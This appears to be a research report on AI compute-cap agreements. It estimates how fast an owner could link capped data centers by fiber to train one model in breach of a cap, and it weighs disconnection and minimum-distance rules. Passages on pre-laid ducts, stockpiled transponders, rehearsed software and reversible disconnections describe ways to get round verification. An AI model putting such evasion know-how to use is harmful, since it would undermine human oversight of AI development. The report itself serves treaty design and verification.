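Other counties approved the same cable right away. One Mercer County commissioner said the county had little choice in the end, because Zayo's registration with the state utilities commission let it more or less force approval.

A competitor, Lightpath, is also building between Columbus and Chicago, and three regional carriers have started the Heartland Fiber Project from Denver to Chicago. w.media's *Lightpath to build long-haul fiber route between Columbus and Chicago* (2026) and PM Global's *700m Heartland Fiber Project launched to support AI driven data centre growth* (2026) give the two projects' schedules.

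| Build | Length | Starting point | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, Chicago–New Jersey | 1,330 km | Construction, by early 2009 | August 2010 | About 18 months |
| Zayo, Mercer County only | Part of one county | First contact, spring 2025 | Summer or fall 2026, if work began promptly | 15–18 months |
| Lightpath, Columbus–Chicago | 630 km, of which 526 km is new | Announcement, May 2026 | Late 2028 (planned) | About 30 months |
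| Heartland, Denver–Chicago | 3,200 km | Construction, summer 2026 | 2027 or 2028 (planned) | 1–2 years |

These times aren't strictly comparable because they start from different points; the Spread and Heartland figures, for instance, leave out planning. But all of them are far longer than 217 days (about seven months), after which joining four capped sites no longer beats using a single site in the simple version of the 10^27-operation example. One capped site could finish three such runs in a row in the time Lightpath needs for its cable.

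### From survey to tested cable

**Survey and design** come first. Engineers choose a path, check for rock, rivers and buried pipes, and draw plans detailed enough for every road authority to review. They also choose sites for the amplifier huts and arrange their electricity supply.

The builder then needs **rights of way**, which are legal permissions to use a strip of land. Private owners, railroads, counties and state road departments may each control part of the route, and one refusal can force a detour. **Permits** cover the work itself, such as crossing a stream or closing a lane. The builder can apply to dozens of offices at once, but can't complete the cable until the slowest one has approved its part.

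Digging is quickest in open country, where a tractor can pull a plow that cuts a narrow slot and feeds in a plastic duct behind it. In residential areas, Spread's contractor planned to drill 150 to 300 meters at a time to avoid tearing up the street. Crews then use compressed air to blow the cable through the duct.

Cable arrives on large drums, and **splicing** joins the lengths. If each drum holds 5 km, a 500 km route has about 100 joints. A cable with 24 strands needs 2,400 splices, or about 200 hours at five minutes each. Twenty technicians could do that in less than two weeks. **Testing** can begin on finished sections while crews are still digging elsewhere.

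The next table gives rough estimates for a new 500 km route. The first column is for a private company working under ordinary rules, and the second is for a government that waives permits, takes the land it needs and already has the cable and equipment.

| Stage | Private company | Government in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and design | 3–6 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Rights of way and permits | 6–18 months | Almost none |
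| Digging and laying cable | 6–18 months | 6–12 weeks |
| Splicing and final tests | 1–3 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Whole build | 15–30 months, with overlaps | 10–20 weeks |

### Whether a shortage of glass would slow the work

Builders in 2026 are reserving cable long before they need it. AT&T signed a supply deal worth more than $3 billion with Corning, an American glassmaker, in September, as construction of AI data centers tightened the market (Blackman, 2026, *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*). Zayo extended its contract with Corning to secure much of the cable for its expansion. Lumen plans to own 58 million miles of fiber by 2031, according to ComSoc Techblog.

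Manufacturers can't increase production quickly. They make fiber by heating and stretching thick glass rods, and a new plant to make the rods takes years to build. A company that ordered cable for a large network in late 2026 without an existing supply contract might therefore wait a long time.

A breakout would need very little cable by comparison. Two pairs of strands can carry 100 terabits per second, so a 24-strand cable would be more than enough. Four such links of 500 km each would take 48,000 km of strand. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reports that Big Fiber's planned networks in Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area will contain over 3 million miles (4.8 million km) of strand. The four links would use about 1% of that. An owner could buy the cable from a distributor or store it for years, and a government could take it from a domestic carrier's warehouse. Shortages of transponders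 and amplifiers would be harder to get around.

### How much a government could speed up the work

Permits and rights of way are the easiest stages to shorten. Mercer County took almost a year to grant permission that its neighbors granted immediately, so most of that delay came from politics and caution. A national government could overrule every county along the route on the same day.

The government could also add crews, since crews can dig different sections at the same time. When a public fiber project in Illinois fell a month behind, officials expected to recover the time by having several contractors work on different routes at once, according to the State of Illinois' *IBOP Update* (2011). On a 500 km route, each of 200 crews would dig 2.5 km, which would take 25 working days at 100 meters per day. The table's estimate of 6 to 12 weeks allows for rivers, rock and bad weather. If all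 four links in a ring were that long, the government would need about 800 crews, four times as many as Spread had in the summer of 2009.

Pennsylvania law requires builders to give notice during design and again 3 to 10 working days before they dig (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 2026). Owners of buried lines use those days to mark where their pipes and cables are. A government could avoid this delay by skipping the notices, but it would risk cutting gas mains and power lines along the route.

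Hanging the cable on existing utility poles would be quicker than burying it. According to Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Not Aerial* (2010), Spread did this for less than 1% of its route, and only where other facilities nearby made a buried cable especially likely to be cut. But an owner who needs a link for just a few months could accept much more risk from storms and accidents. Armies even run field cable along the ground.

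Secrecy would be harder at this speed, even for a government. Schneier (2009), in *Secret Government Communications Cables Buried Around Washington, DC*, reproduces an account of a rail project near the capital, where the engineer in charge of moving the utility lines had heard about the secret cables and the black vehicles that would arrive if anyone hit one. People who dig for a living tend to learn where such cables are, even if they don't know what the cables are for.

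### What emergency repairs show

Telephone companies have restored connections quickly after disasters. The attacks of September 11, 2001, badly damaged a Verizon telephone exchange next to the World Trade Center. Crews ran temporary cables out of its windows and along the streets, and the New York Stock Exchange reopened six days after the attacks. The cables had to cover only a few city blocks.

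The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 did far more damage in Japan. NTT, the country's largest telephone company, counted about 90 severed long-distance routes and some 6,300 km of damaged overhead cable near the coast. It had nearly all the affected exchanges working again by the end of April, about seven weeks later. NTT didn't have to replace all the damaged cable first, because it could send traffic around many of the breaks and reopen exchanges without reconnecting neighborhoods that the wave had destroyed.

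A repair is much easier than a new route. The company already has the right to use the land and knows where its cable runs. Most of the ducts, poles and amplifier huts usually survive, so crews only bridge the gaps. Roads may already be closed to other traffic, and nobody objects to the noise. A government laying a new cable would have none of this equipment in place, though it could give its crews the same freedom from paperwork.

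No government appears to have published a case of laying hundreds of kilometers of entirely new fiber within weeks. The 10 to 20 weeks in the table are therefore a guess about what is physically possible, and a first attempt would probably take longer.

### When new cable is worth laying

An owner who starts the 10^27-operation run at one site and adds three others after 10 to 20 weeks would finish between day 125 and day 177, instead of on day 289 with one site alone. Even the slowest case saves almost four months. New cable could therefore help a government that was willing to use emergency powers and had prepared everything else. A private company that started from nothing and took 15 months would gain nothing for this run, because one site would have finished it by then.

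The result changes for larger runs, where long construction times give no protection because the build can finish well before the run does. One capped site would need 7.9 years for 10^28 operations. If the owner added three more sites after an ordinary build of two and a half years, the run would take 3.9 years.

Developers are more likely to need short stretches of new cable than 500 km routes, because existing fiber often comes close to a data center. The contractor in West Penn Township said it could start about a month after getting its permits, and the work in Lawrence Township was to take three to four weeks. At that pace, a stretch the length of a township would take about two months after approval, and the run would finish around day 117. If the county were reluctant, the same stretch could take over a year.

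### Cable laid before anyone needs it

Construction time adds to breakout time only if construction starts after the decision to break the limit. If the cable is already laid and the equipment is in storage, linking the data centers takes three to nine weeks, the same as over dark fiber leased in advance. The earlier years of surveying and digging may have been entirely legal.

Companies have many commercial reasons to lay such cables. *AI pushes fiber demand into a new phase, says Zayo* (Tomás, 2026) describes how training AI models and running them for customers both require larger connections between more scattered places. One example is Google's dark fiber deal with Verizon, covered in *Verizon scores $1 billion Google deal to connect its data centers* (Cawley, 2026). An owner of several capped sites could give the same explanation for its own cables, and it might be true at the time.

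Cost is no obstacle either. At Spread's cost per kilometer, which is close to Heartland's, four 80 km links would cost about $72 million, or around 0.6% of the $12 billion cost of the chips at the four sites.

A cable built for another purpose could also link AI data centers. Spread built its line to save traders a millisecond, but designed it for 400 strands, and each link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network needs only 240. If enough strands are free, the line could now carry training updates between AI sites near Chicago and New Jersey. Other customers may have taken them, so an existing cable doesn't guarantee a link.

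Empty ducts make early preparation even cheaper. Builders usually bury several ducts in one trench and leave some unused. The plans for West Penn Township showed three ducts, and Lightpath and Zayo are also laying more than one. A crew can later blow a new cable through an empty duct, often at several kilometers per day, without reopening the trench. The parties to an agreement that relied on construction time for warning would therefore have to track empty ducts as well as dark strands.

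Such records may not exist outside the companies that own the ducts. In Mercer County, Zayo got its permits without telling officials whose fiber would run through the ducts.

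## Links that already exist at Microsoft and in China

Some owners have already laid and tested the fiber between their AI sites. Microsoft has joined its largest American data centers with a network meant for training, and the Chinese government is connecting data centers across the country. If an agreement capped such sites but left the links in place, an owner who decided to break the limit would already have done most of the work of joining them.

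### Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Fairwater is Microsoft's design for very large AI data centers. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and the next month Microsoft announced that it had connected Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's AI Wide Area Network, or AI WAN, links them. It also reaches some of the company's older AI clusters and will extend to sites under construction in other states.

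Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the network is meant to let several sites work on one training job and finish it in weeks instead of months. The sites are far apart because Microsoft could not get enough land and electricity in one place.

Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, increasing its total by more than a quarter in one year. That figure is probably the combined length of individual strands, since 120,000 miles of route would nearly equal Zayo's whole network. Measured in strands, it is about 0.6% of Zayo's total. If all 120,000 miles ran directly between Wisconsin and Atlanta, they would form about 85 pairs and could carry 4.4 petabits per second. The real route must have fewer pairs, because the fiber also serves other sites.

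Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes all 120,000 miles of fiber as new, but the company says elsewhere that it had acquired some of it years earlier and repurposed it. An owner with old fiber on the right routes can therefore build part of such a network without digging.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the capacity of the Wisconsin–Atlanta route. Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, quotes Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, as saying in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, put the planned capacity at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits. The 300 and 400 terabit figures could each describe the whole network or a single route. But 100 terabits per second on each link is enough for the four capped sites in the earlier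 example, so the network is probably fast enough for a breakout of that size. Ten petabits per second on each link would exceed even what Epoch AI's 23-site design needs.

The link was in place before one of the two sites was working. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of land clearing to July 2023 and the start of operation to April 2026, five months after Microsoft announced the connection. When a site takes almost three years to build, the owner can install the fiber during construction without adding any delay.

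Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site now has 446,000 H100-equivalents. To comply with a cap of 100,000, Microsoft would have to remove or shut down more than three-quarters of them. The fiber would remain, with far more capacity than a site under the cap would normally need.

### Whether anyone has trained across the two sites

During a tour of the Atlanta site, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a training job could combine the chips there with those in Wisconsin (Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*). But he was describing what Microsoft had designed the network to do, and nobody appears to have announced a finished model trained across the two sites by early December 2026.

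Microsoft trained its own best-documented model without the link. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run on about 8,000 chips at one site and mentions Phoenix as the main location. The team used a single site to keep the chips uniform and the network stable. The model uses 35 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which took roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. One site at the cap could do that in two days, so Microsoft had little reason to use a second. OpenAI, which Epoch AI thinks is a likely user of the Wisconsin site, trains larger models and would gain more from linking sites.

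Training in more than one data center is established practice elsewhere. Google trained the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, at several sites. According to Lockwood, who cites Google's paper on the model, Google put its chips into groups of 4,096, each holding a full copy of the model. The groups synchronized with one another within and between data centers, which is ordinary data parallelism.

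OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, according to Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT-4.5*.

Even so, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said in November 2025 that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions (groups of data centers in the same area), because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. His remark is compatible with the earlier runs if their data centers were fairly close together, but the distances are unpublished. Google and OpenAI have shown that joint training works for leading models, though perhaps not over 1,130 km.

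### East Data, West Computing

In 2022, the Chinese government launched East Data, West Computing, a program that moves computing work from the crowded east to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the plan includes eight hub areas and ten large clusters of data centers, meant to form one national computing network. It compares the program to China's earlier projects for moving water, electricity and gas over long distances.

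Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run most of China's long-distance fiber and also operate data centers. The state therefore controls the links and many of the sites, and could order a carrier to connect the sites.

Most of the program's traffic is unrelated to joint training. A company in Shanghai might send a job to one data center in Gansu and get back the result, which requires a good connection but no synchronization between sites. The program is therefore good evidence that fiber reaches the western data centers, but weaker evidence that chips in different hubs could train one model together, since that also takes suitable switches and software. The government is at least interested in such technology. A Chinese planning document translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for breakthroughs in computing networks and in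 coordinating pooled storage.

### What the Chinese test network has shown

Stronger claims about joint training come from a separate research network, the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It connects about 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical links. Its designers aim for "deterministic" networking, meaning data arrives within a guaranteed time even when other traffic is heavy.

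The facility entered service in December 2025. Gizmodo (2025) reported that it could pool computing centers across about 2,000 km and reach 98% of the efficiency of a single center. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, gave that figure to the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. It is unclear how many chips were involved and whether Liu was describing a full training run, a short test or a design target.

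There is a better record of a simpler test. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the network moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. The average speed was

(72 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ (1.6 × 3,600) = 10^11 bits per second,

or 100 gigabits per second. That is no more than one leased wavelength can carry, and a fortieth of the capacity of each link in the earlier 106-day run. Tom's Hardware, which put the distance at 1,000 km, also described the early demonstrations as centered on moving large amounts of data.

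Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency* gives a time of about 16 seconds per training step for very large models, which can be used to check whether 98% is plausible. If 2% of that time is lost to distance, the chips can wait only about 0.3 seconds per step. At 16 bits per parameter, each exchange for a model with 300 billion parameters is 4.8 terabits. Sending that would take 48 seconds at the speed of the telescope transfer, and doing it in 0.3 seconds would require about 15 terabits per second. If the chips kept calculating during the exchange, 300 gigabits per second would be enough.

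The claim is therefore believable if the network has several times the capacity used in the telescope test, or if the software sends much less data. Nvidia's published test reached over 96% at half the distance, so 98% would be a modest improvement. But the 98% figure comes from a project director announcing a finished project, so a treaty designer should rely more on the Nvidia result.

The network's flexibility may matter more than its speed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering describes it as programmable and virtualized, which normally means that operators can use software to reserve part of a network for one user. The government might therefore need no new equipment to connect two computing centers already on the network.

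### Hours or days to start a joint run

An owner whose sites are already linked still has to free the chips, bring the training data to every site and start the software.

Freeing the chips can be quick. Microsoft designed its network to shift AI work between sites as needed. A training job regularly saves its progress, so staff can stop it and lose little work. Chips that serve customers take longer to free unless the owner cuts those customers off.

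Copying the training data doesn't take long either. The 83 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up about 330 terabytes at four bytes each. Sending one copy would take a little over seven hours at the speed of the Chinese telescope transfer, or 11 minutes at 4 terabits per second. The owner could also store a copy at every site in advance.

Starting the software is the least predictable part. The MAI-Thinking-1 run is some guide. It lasted about three weeks, judging from Microsoft's figures for lost time, and made no progress for only 14 hours of that, including all the restarts after failures. A job spread across four sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would be much harder to start, but a team that had rehearsed could probably do it within a few days.

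A team that hadn't rehearsed might need months. Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. The company did several very large trial runs first. After the real run began, its projected finish was at one point around two years away, and moved much closer only as engineers fixed problems. Some of this work is becoming easier to avoid. Lockwood notes that Nvidia has proposed adding support for links between data centers to NCCL, the software library its chips use to exchange data.

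Under a pure site cap, an owner could legally rehearse over the real links. Suppose it then starts the 10^27-operation run at one site and adds three more. The run would finish on day 73 if they joined after one day, or on day 78 if they joined after a week. Without a cap, the Wisconsin site could do the run alone in about 65 days with all its current chips. A cap that left the links in place would therefore delay the run by only one or two weeks.

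### Taking a link apart

To restore some of the delay, the parties could require owners to disconnect their sites. The added delay depends on how quickly an owner could reconnect them. The estimates below assume four capped sites whose owner has already tested the links and the software. The owner starts at one site on the first day and prepares the software while crews restore the links, so linking the sites takes at least a day.

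| Step required by the agreement | Time to reverse it | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the channels in software | Minutes | Day 73 |
| Sealing ports or strands | Hours | Day 73 |
| Cutting each cable in one place | About a day | Day 73 |
| Pulling the last few kilometers of cable out of its duct | 1–3 weeks | Day 78–88 |
| Removing the transponders but letting the owner store them | 2–5 weeks | Day 83–99 |
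| Removing a short stretch of both cable and duct | About 2 months | Day 117 |
| Destroying the transponders or sending them abroad | Over 13 months, at late-2026 delivery times | Day 289, at one site |

Switching off channels achieves almost nothing by itself, because the owner can switch them back on. Microsoft writes the operating system for the switches inside its Fairwater sites, so an inspector would have to rely on the company's own software to check whether a connection was off.

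**Seals** don't slow anyone down much either. A technician can break one and plug in a cable in minutes, and most of the work is repeating this at every port. Seals are useful because an inspector or a sensor can detect that one has been broken.

**Cutting the fiber** is reversible, since carriers repair accidental cuts all the time. At five minutes per splice, one technician could rejoin 24 strands in two hours. A cable with 288 strands would take 24 hours of work, which several people could share. A cable cut in many places would take longer to repair, but long-distance cables often contain other customers' strands, so those customers would lose service too.

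Removing a stretch of cable near each site avoids that problem if only the data center uses that stretch, but the cable is easy to replace if the empty duct is still there. If the agreement also required removing the duct, the owner would have to dig to restore the link, which would take about two months once it had permits, or less for a government in a hurry.

Removing the transponders is probably the most useful step, since it leaves the fiber in place and removes the part that is hardest to buy. The time gained depends almost entirely on what happens to them. If they sit in the owner's storeroom, technicians can reinstall and test them within weeks. If the owner has to destroy them, it must order new ones and wait for delivery. Under an agreement, inspectors could also store them in another country and return them if the agreement ends.

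An owner who had secretly stockpiled the 40 transponders needed for the slower, 4-terabit links could get around even that, and finish the run in about 106 days plus part of the installation time. The long delay in the table also depends on a shortage that may have ended by the time an agreement takes effect. If equipment were available in three months, the same owner could finish around day 140.

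On a route as long as Wisconsin to Atlanta, the parties could also remove the amplifiers. With the usual spacing, a direct route would have about 14 huts. To restore the link, the owner would have to send crews to every hut and realign the whole chain, although crews could work at several huts at once. Where a carrier owns the huts, inspectors would have to take out only the amplifiers for the owner's strands.

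The Iran deal used both easily reversible and nearly permanent steps. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring, so it could put them back into use. It also removed the core of its Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, so it could not reverse that step without building a new core.

Owners would resist removing links because they also use them for backups, moving customers' work between sites and keeping services running when a site fails.

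An agreement might spare those uses by removing only dedicated AI networks. Microsoft's AI network appears to make up about a fifth of the company's fiber, so most of its fiber would remain. That would leave a serious gap, because with low-communication training the four sites might need only one 400-gigabit channel per link, which the remaining fiber could carry. To close the gap, the agreement would also have to limit how much data each site could exchange over its ordinary connections.

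## Whether a minimum distance between sites would slow a link-up

The parties to an agreement could require capped sites to be far apart, as the ABM Treaty did with missile defenses, instead of dismantling the links between them. Distance could hinder a breakout by slowing training or by making the link take longer to set up. It slows training only slightly, judging from a test Nvidia ran in Oracle data centers in 2025.

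### The test between Chicago and Virginia

NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at an Oracle site in Chicago, then on the same number of chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The chips ran at 51% of their peak rate at the single site and 49% across the two, so the pair was just over 96% as efficient as the single site. If four capped sites lost the same share, the run of 10^27 operations would take 75 days instead of 72.

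A signal took 21 milliseconds to reach the other site and return. It would have taken only 10 milliseconds through 1,000 km of fiber. Equipment may account for some of the difference, but the cable probably took an indirect route and could have been as long as 2,100 km. The result may therefore hold for sites farther apart than these two.

Nvidia hid most of the delay by changing how the chips combine their gradients. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model. Each chip then exchanges only that slice with a partner at the other site. Finally, the chips at each site share the combined slices. This greatly reduces the traffic on the long link. Nvidia also divided the exchange into chunks, so that the chips could send finished parts of the gradient while calculating the rest.

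Nvidia doesn't appear to have published the capacity of the link, and 1,536 chips per site is far below a cap of 100,000. But signals travel at the same speed whatever the size of the sites, so the finding about delay should also apply to larger ones. The test is weaker evidence about capacity, because larger models have larger gradients to exchange.

### Why a few milliseconds cost so little

In the earlier four-site example, each training step lasts 17 seconds. If the sites form a ring with 80 km links, the data spends about 1.6 milliseconds per step traveling around it. This rises to 20 milliseconds with 1,000 km links and 96 milliseconds with 4,800 km links, each about the length of a cable across the United States. Over all 370,000 steps, the delays add up to 10 minutes, 2 hours and 10 hours, respectively. Travel time alone would not noticeably slow this run at any minimum distance possible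 on Earth.

That calculation assumes that the data goes around the ring once per step. Software designed for a single building may make many small exchanges, each of which must wait for the last. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a case at Meta, with groups of 1,024 chips that made 62 exchanges per step. A delay of one millisecond, the time light takes to travel about 200 km of fiber, made the steps much longer.

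Li and colleagues also sent data through spools of fiber up to 500 km long. The time for most exchanges grew in proportion to the distance, but beyond 100 km the engineers had to adjust the settings by hand for the largest ones. Meta's links between regions also lose over 20 times as many packets as links inside a building. The usual recovery method is to resend the lost packet and everything sent after it, which means resending more data on a long link because more is in transit. An owner would therefore need to prepare the software for long distances, but could do this in advance at a single site, using spools of fiber or artificial delays.

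Distance rules out some ways of dividing the work. With tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation within each layer and must combine their results before the next layer can begin. A model with 100 layers might need 400 exchanges for each portion of text. At 5 milliseconds each, the chips would wait two seconds per portion, so a training step that handled 20 portions in turn would take 40 seconds longer. Exchanges are similarly frequent in context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips, and in expert parallelism, which puts different parts of a sparse model on different chips. Nvidia considers all three unsuitable for links between distant data centers, and Meta confines them to one part of a building.

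Pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers, tolerates delay better. It can also be faster than data parallelism when the link has little capacity. In one of Meta's tests, it was 49% faster for a sparse model, which has 128 parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token.

Haim reported that training across sites 83 km apart in Georgia stayed close to same-site speed, even with the method that requires the most communication. A longer minimum distance would probably rule out using that method between sites. But an owner with 100,000 chips at each site can keep the communication-heavy methods inside each site and use data parallelism between them.

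A very low cap would make distance matter more. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, while a two-trillion-parameter model takes up 4,000 gigabytes and training needs several times that. An owner would have to divide every copy of the model among many sites, which would then exchange data much more often. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes one way to reduce the time lost to these exchanges, a form of pipeline parallelism that keeps calculating while data travels between data centers.

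### What a longer link needs

Distance has a larger effect on the equipment. The table compares three links of different lengths, each with a capacity of 100 terabits per second. The numbers of fiber owners in it are guesses.

| | 80 km | 1,000 km | 4,800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time, one way | 0.4 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Amplifier huts | None | About 12 | About 60 |
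| Capacity of one fiber pair, in terabits per second | 77 | 67 | 34 |
| Pairs needed | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Transponders, both ends together | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Type of transponder | Standard | Extended range | Ultra-long range |
| Likely fiber owners | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–5 |

A fiber pair carries less over a long distance because every amplifier adds noise, and engineers have to send fewer bits in each channel to keep errors rare. According to Gazettabyte's *Ciena sends a 1.6T optical lambda over a 470km link*, 24 channels of 1.6 terabits per second fill one of the two bands of light that carriers commonly use, and the two bands together carry 77 terabits per second. *Optimization of Long-Haul C+L+S Systems* (2024) calculates about 67.5 terabits per second over 1,000 km, divided into ten spans of 100 km.

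IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) reports that Lumen and the equipment maker Ciena sent 1.2 terabits per second in one channel over 3,050 km of working network. Acacia, which makes transponders, describes a 400-gigabit channel that crossed 4,600 km on an undersea cable between Sydney and Perth. If every channel carried 400 gigabits per second and took up as much spectrum as in a similar test between Chicago and Denver, a pair of fiber strands would carry about 34 terabits per second. That estimate is probably too low, since better equipment could fit more into each channel. Even at that rate, the owner would need only one more pair than at 80 km.

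The type of transponder needed also depends on the distance. Acacia gives a reach of about 120 km for standard plug-in models, about 1,000 km for extended-range models and over 3,000 km for the longest-range models. An owner with a stockpile of standard models couldn't simply use them on a much longer link.

Amplifier huts are the main difference between an 80 km link and a 1,000 km link. Meta (2025) notes that the failure of one hut stops all traffic on the route. A hut with no room for more equipment also limits what the whole route can carry. Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks* cites an extreme case in which a customer would have needed 22 new huts for its AI traffic.

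A lack of space in the huts would rarely stop a small breakout, because two or three extra fiber pairs need little room. Ciena's newer amplifiers handle up to 128 pairs in a single rack, so with them even Epoch AI's 23-site design, which has 120 pairs on each link, would need only one rack per hut.

New huts may soon be quicker to install. Most huts today are heavy buildings that arrive on special trucks and need a crane and a concrete foundation. Meta has designed one made of panels that two people can carry, and wants crews to put up the building and its equipment in three to four days. It suggests manufacturers could keep 500 of these huts ready to ship the next day. At one every 80 km, they would cover 40,000 km of route.

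### How distance changes each route

How much these differences lengthen link-up time depends heavily on how the owner gets the fiber. The next table gives rough estimates for longer distances, extending the earlier ones. These assume that the carrier already has equipment on the leased route, that the owner of spare fiber has transponders and amplifiers in storage, and that a private company lays the new cable.

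| How the owner gets the link | 80 km | 1,000 km | 4,800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased wavelengths | 1–90 days | 1–90 days | 30–120 days |
| Spare fiber | 6–20 weeks | 10–30 weeks | 14–42 weeks |
| New cable | 6–24 months | 18–36 months | 2–4 years |

A carrier can deliver a leased wavelength over 1,000 km about as quickly as over 80 km, because its amplifiers are already working. Zayo's on-demand route from Atlanta to Dallas, for example, is more than 1,100 km long.

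A European trial in June 2025 covered an even longer distance. GÉANT, which runs a network for universities and researchers, used commercially available equipment to send a 400-gigabit channel from London through Paris, Geneva, Frankfurt and Amsterdam and back. Acacia, which supplied the transponders, says the loop was 3,403 km long. The channel passed through 42 amplifier sites and seven switching points on GÉANT's working network.

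A 1,000 km route is more likely than an 80 km route to have a section without room for an order of ten channels. But two remote campuses 80 km apart may have no working route between them, while two campuses near large cities 1,000 km apart may have several. The minimum distance would then favor the pair that is easier to link.

**Spare fiber** takes longer to bring into use over a long distance because the owner has to install amplifiers in every hut and then balance the strength of all the channels along the chain. The owner may also have to negotiate with several fiber companies and arrange more splices. In the 10^27-operation example, the run would finish between day 125 and day 230 with 1,000 km links and between day 104 and day 177 with 80 km links, so the longer distance would delay the model by three to eight weeks.

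That delay could be much longer for an owner without a stockpile, because the shortage of optical equipment could also hold up the amplifiers, which an 80 km link doesn't need along the route.

**New cable** costs more and takes more workers over longer distances, but a longer route doesn't necessarily take longer to build. Lightpath plans to spend about 30 months on its 630 km route, while the builders of the 3,200 km Heartland route expect construction to take one to two years. Permits and the number of crews explain more of this difference than distance does. But longer routes pass through more jurisdictions, and Epoch AI expects permits for construction across state lines to be complicated.

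A government in a hurry could make up for the distance by using more crews. If each crew digs 2.5 km, four 80 km links take 128 crews, and four 1,000 km links take 1,600. That is nearly eight times as many crews as Spread had in the summer of 2009, and about 12,800 people. At Spread's cost per kilometer, the four longer cables would cost about $900 million, or 7.5% of the cost of the chips at the four sites. That cost would still not prevent the link-up, but a government would struggle to find that many crews at short notice.

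Few owners would need to dig the whole way between sites. American companies had installed about 257,000 km of fiber routes between cities by 1998, according to Meta. An owner would normally dig only from each site to the nearest suitable cable, and that distance is the same whether the sites are 80 km or 1,000 km apart.

A minimum distance therefore adds delay only if the owner can't use the fastest option. It would barely delay an owner who needed 4 terabits per second and could lease that capacity, and it wouldn't delay one whose links were already working. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are already linked, would comply with a 1,000 km rule today.

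### No AI proposal sets a minimum distance

No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to include a minimum distance between sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which is a distance rule. Five of the proposals would restrict the speed or capacity of connections, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closest, suggesting that an agreement could restrict the "form, size, quantity, and location" of large computing facilities, but it doesn't propose a distance.

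MIRI's draft agreement would gather chips into fewer places rather than spread them out. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that MIRI also considered keeping data centers away from cities but decided against it. MIRI expects that governments could shut down a data center that broke the rules without much harm to people nearby, and notes that many data centers are already near cities.

The draft's definition of a cluster would also cover two sites that train one model, however far apart they are. The definition, quoted in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections above 25 gigabits per second or work together over a network.

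### What a distance rule could achieve

A modest minimum distance would prevent an owner from dividing one campus into several "sites" on neighboring plots. The owner could connect such sites with cables across its own land, without a carrier or a permit. The shortest links wouldn't need long-distance transponders, since some optical equipment made for use inside data centers reaches 2 km. If the sites had to be farther apart, the owner would need transponders and probably someone else's fiber or land.

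Standard transponders reach their limit at about 120 km, beyond which a link needs at least one amplifier site. A minimum distance of 150 km would therefore force most owners to use a carrier's amplifier huts or build their own. Each additional kilometer beyond that would slow a link-up less. A 1,000 km link needs a different transponder, more of the same equipment, and perhaps another contract, but otherwise no new kind of work.

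Longer routes also give authorities more places to disconnect the link if they want to stop a training run. A 1,000 km cable crosses many properties and depends on power at about a dozen huts. If the route crossed a border, a second government could also disconnect it. A minimum distance would therefore help even if the owner had finished the link years earlier.

The rule would also be easy to verify, because anyone with satellite images can measure the distance between two large data centers. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips were where the owner said they were. Scher and Thiergart describe how timing a chip's replies to servers around the world could help to verify its location, since the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. They think existing chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

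### What it would cost

A long minimum distance would severely limit the number of sites. Under a 1,000 km rule, sites packed as closely as allowed would each take up about 870,000 km². The contiguous United States covers about 8 million km², so it could fit roughly a dozen, counting the extra sites that fit along its edges. At 100,000 H100-equivalents each, they would hold about 1.2 million, less than twice as many as Meta's Prometheus site. The rule would slow AI development mainly by limiting the country's total computing power, which the parties could do more simply with a direct limit.

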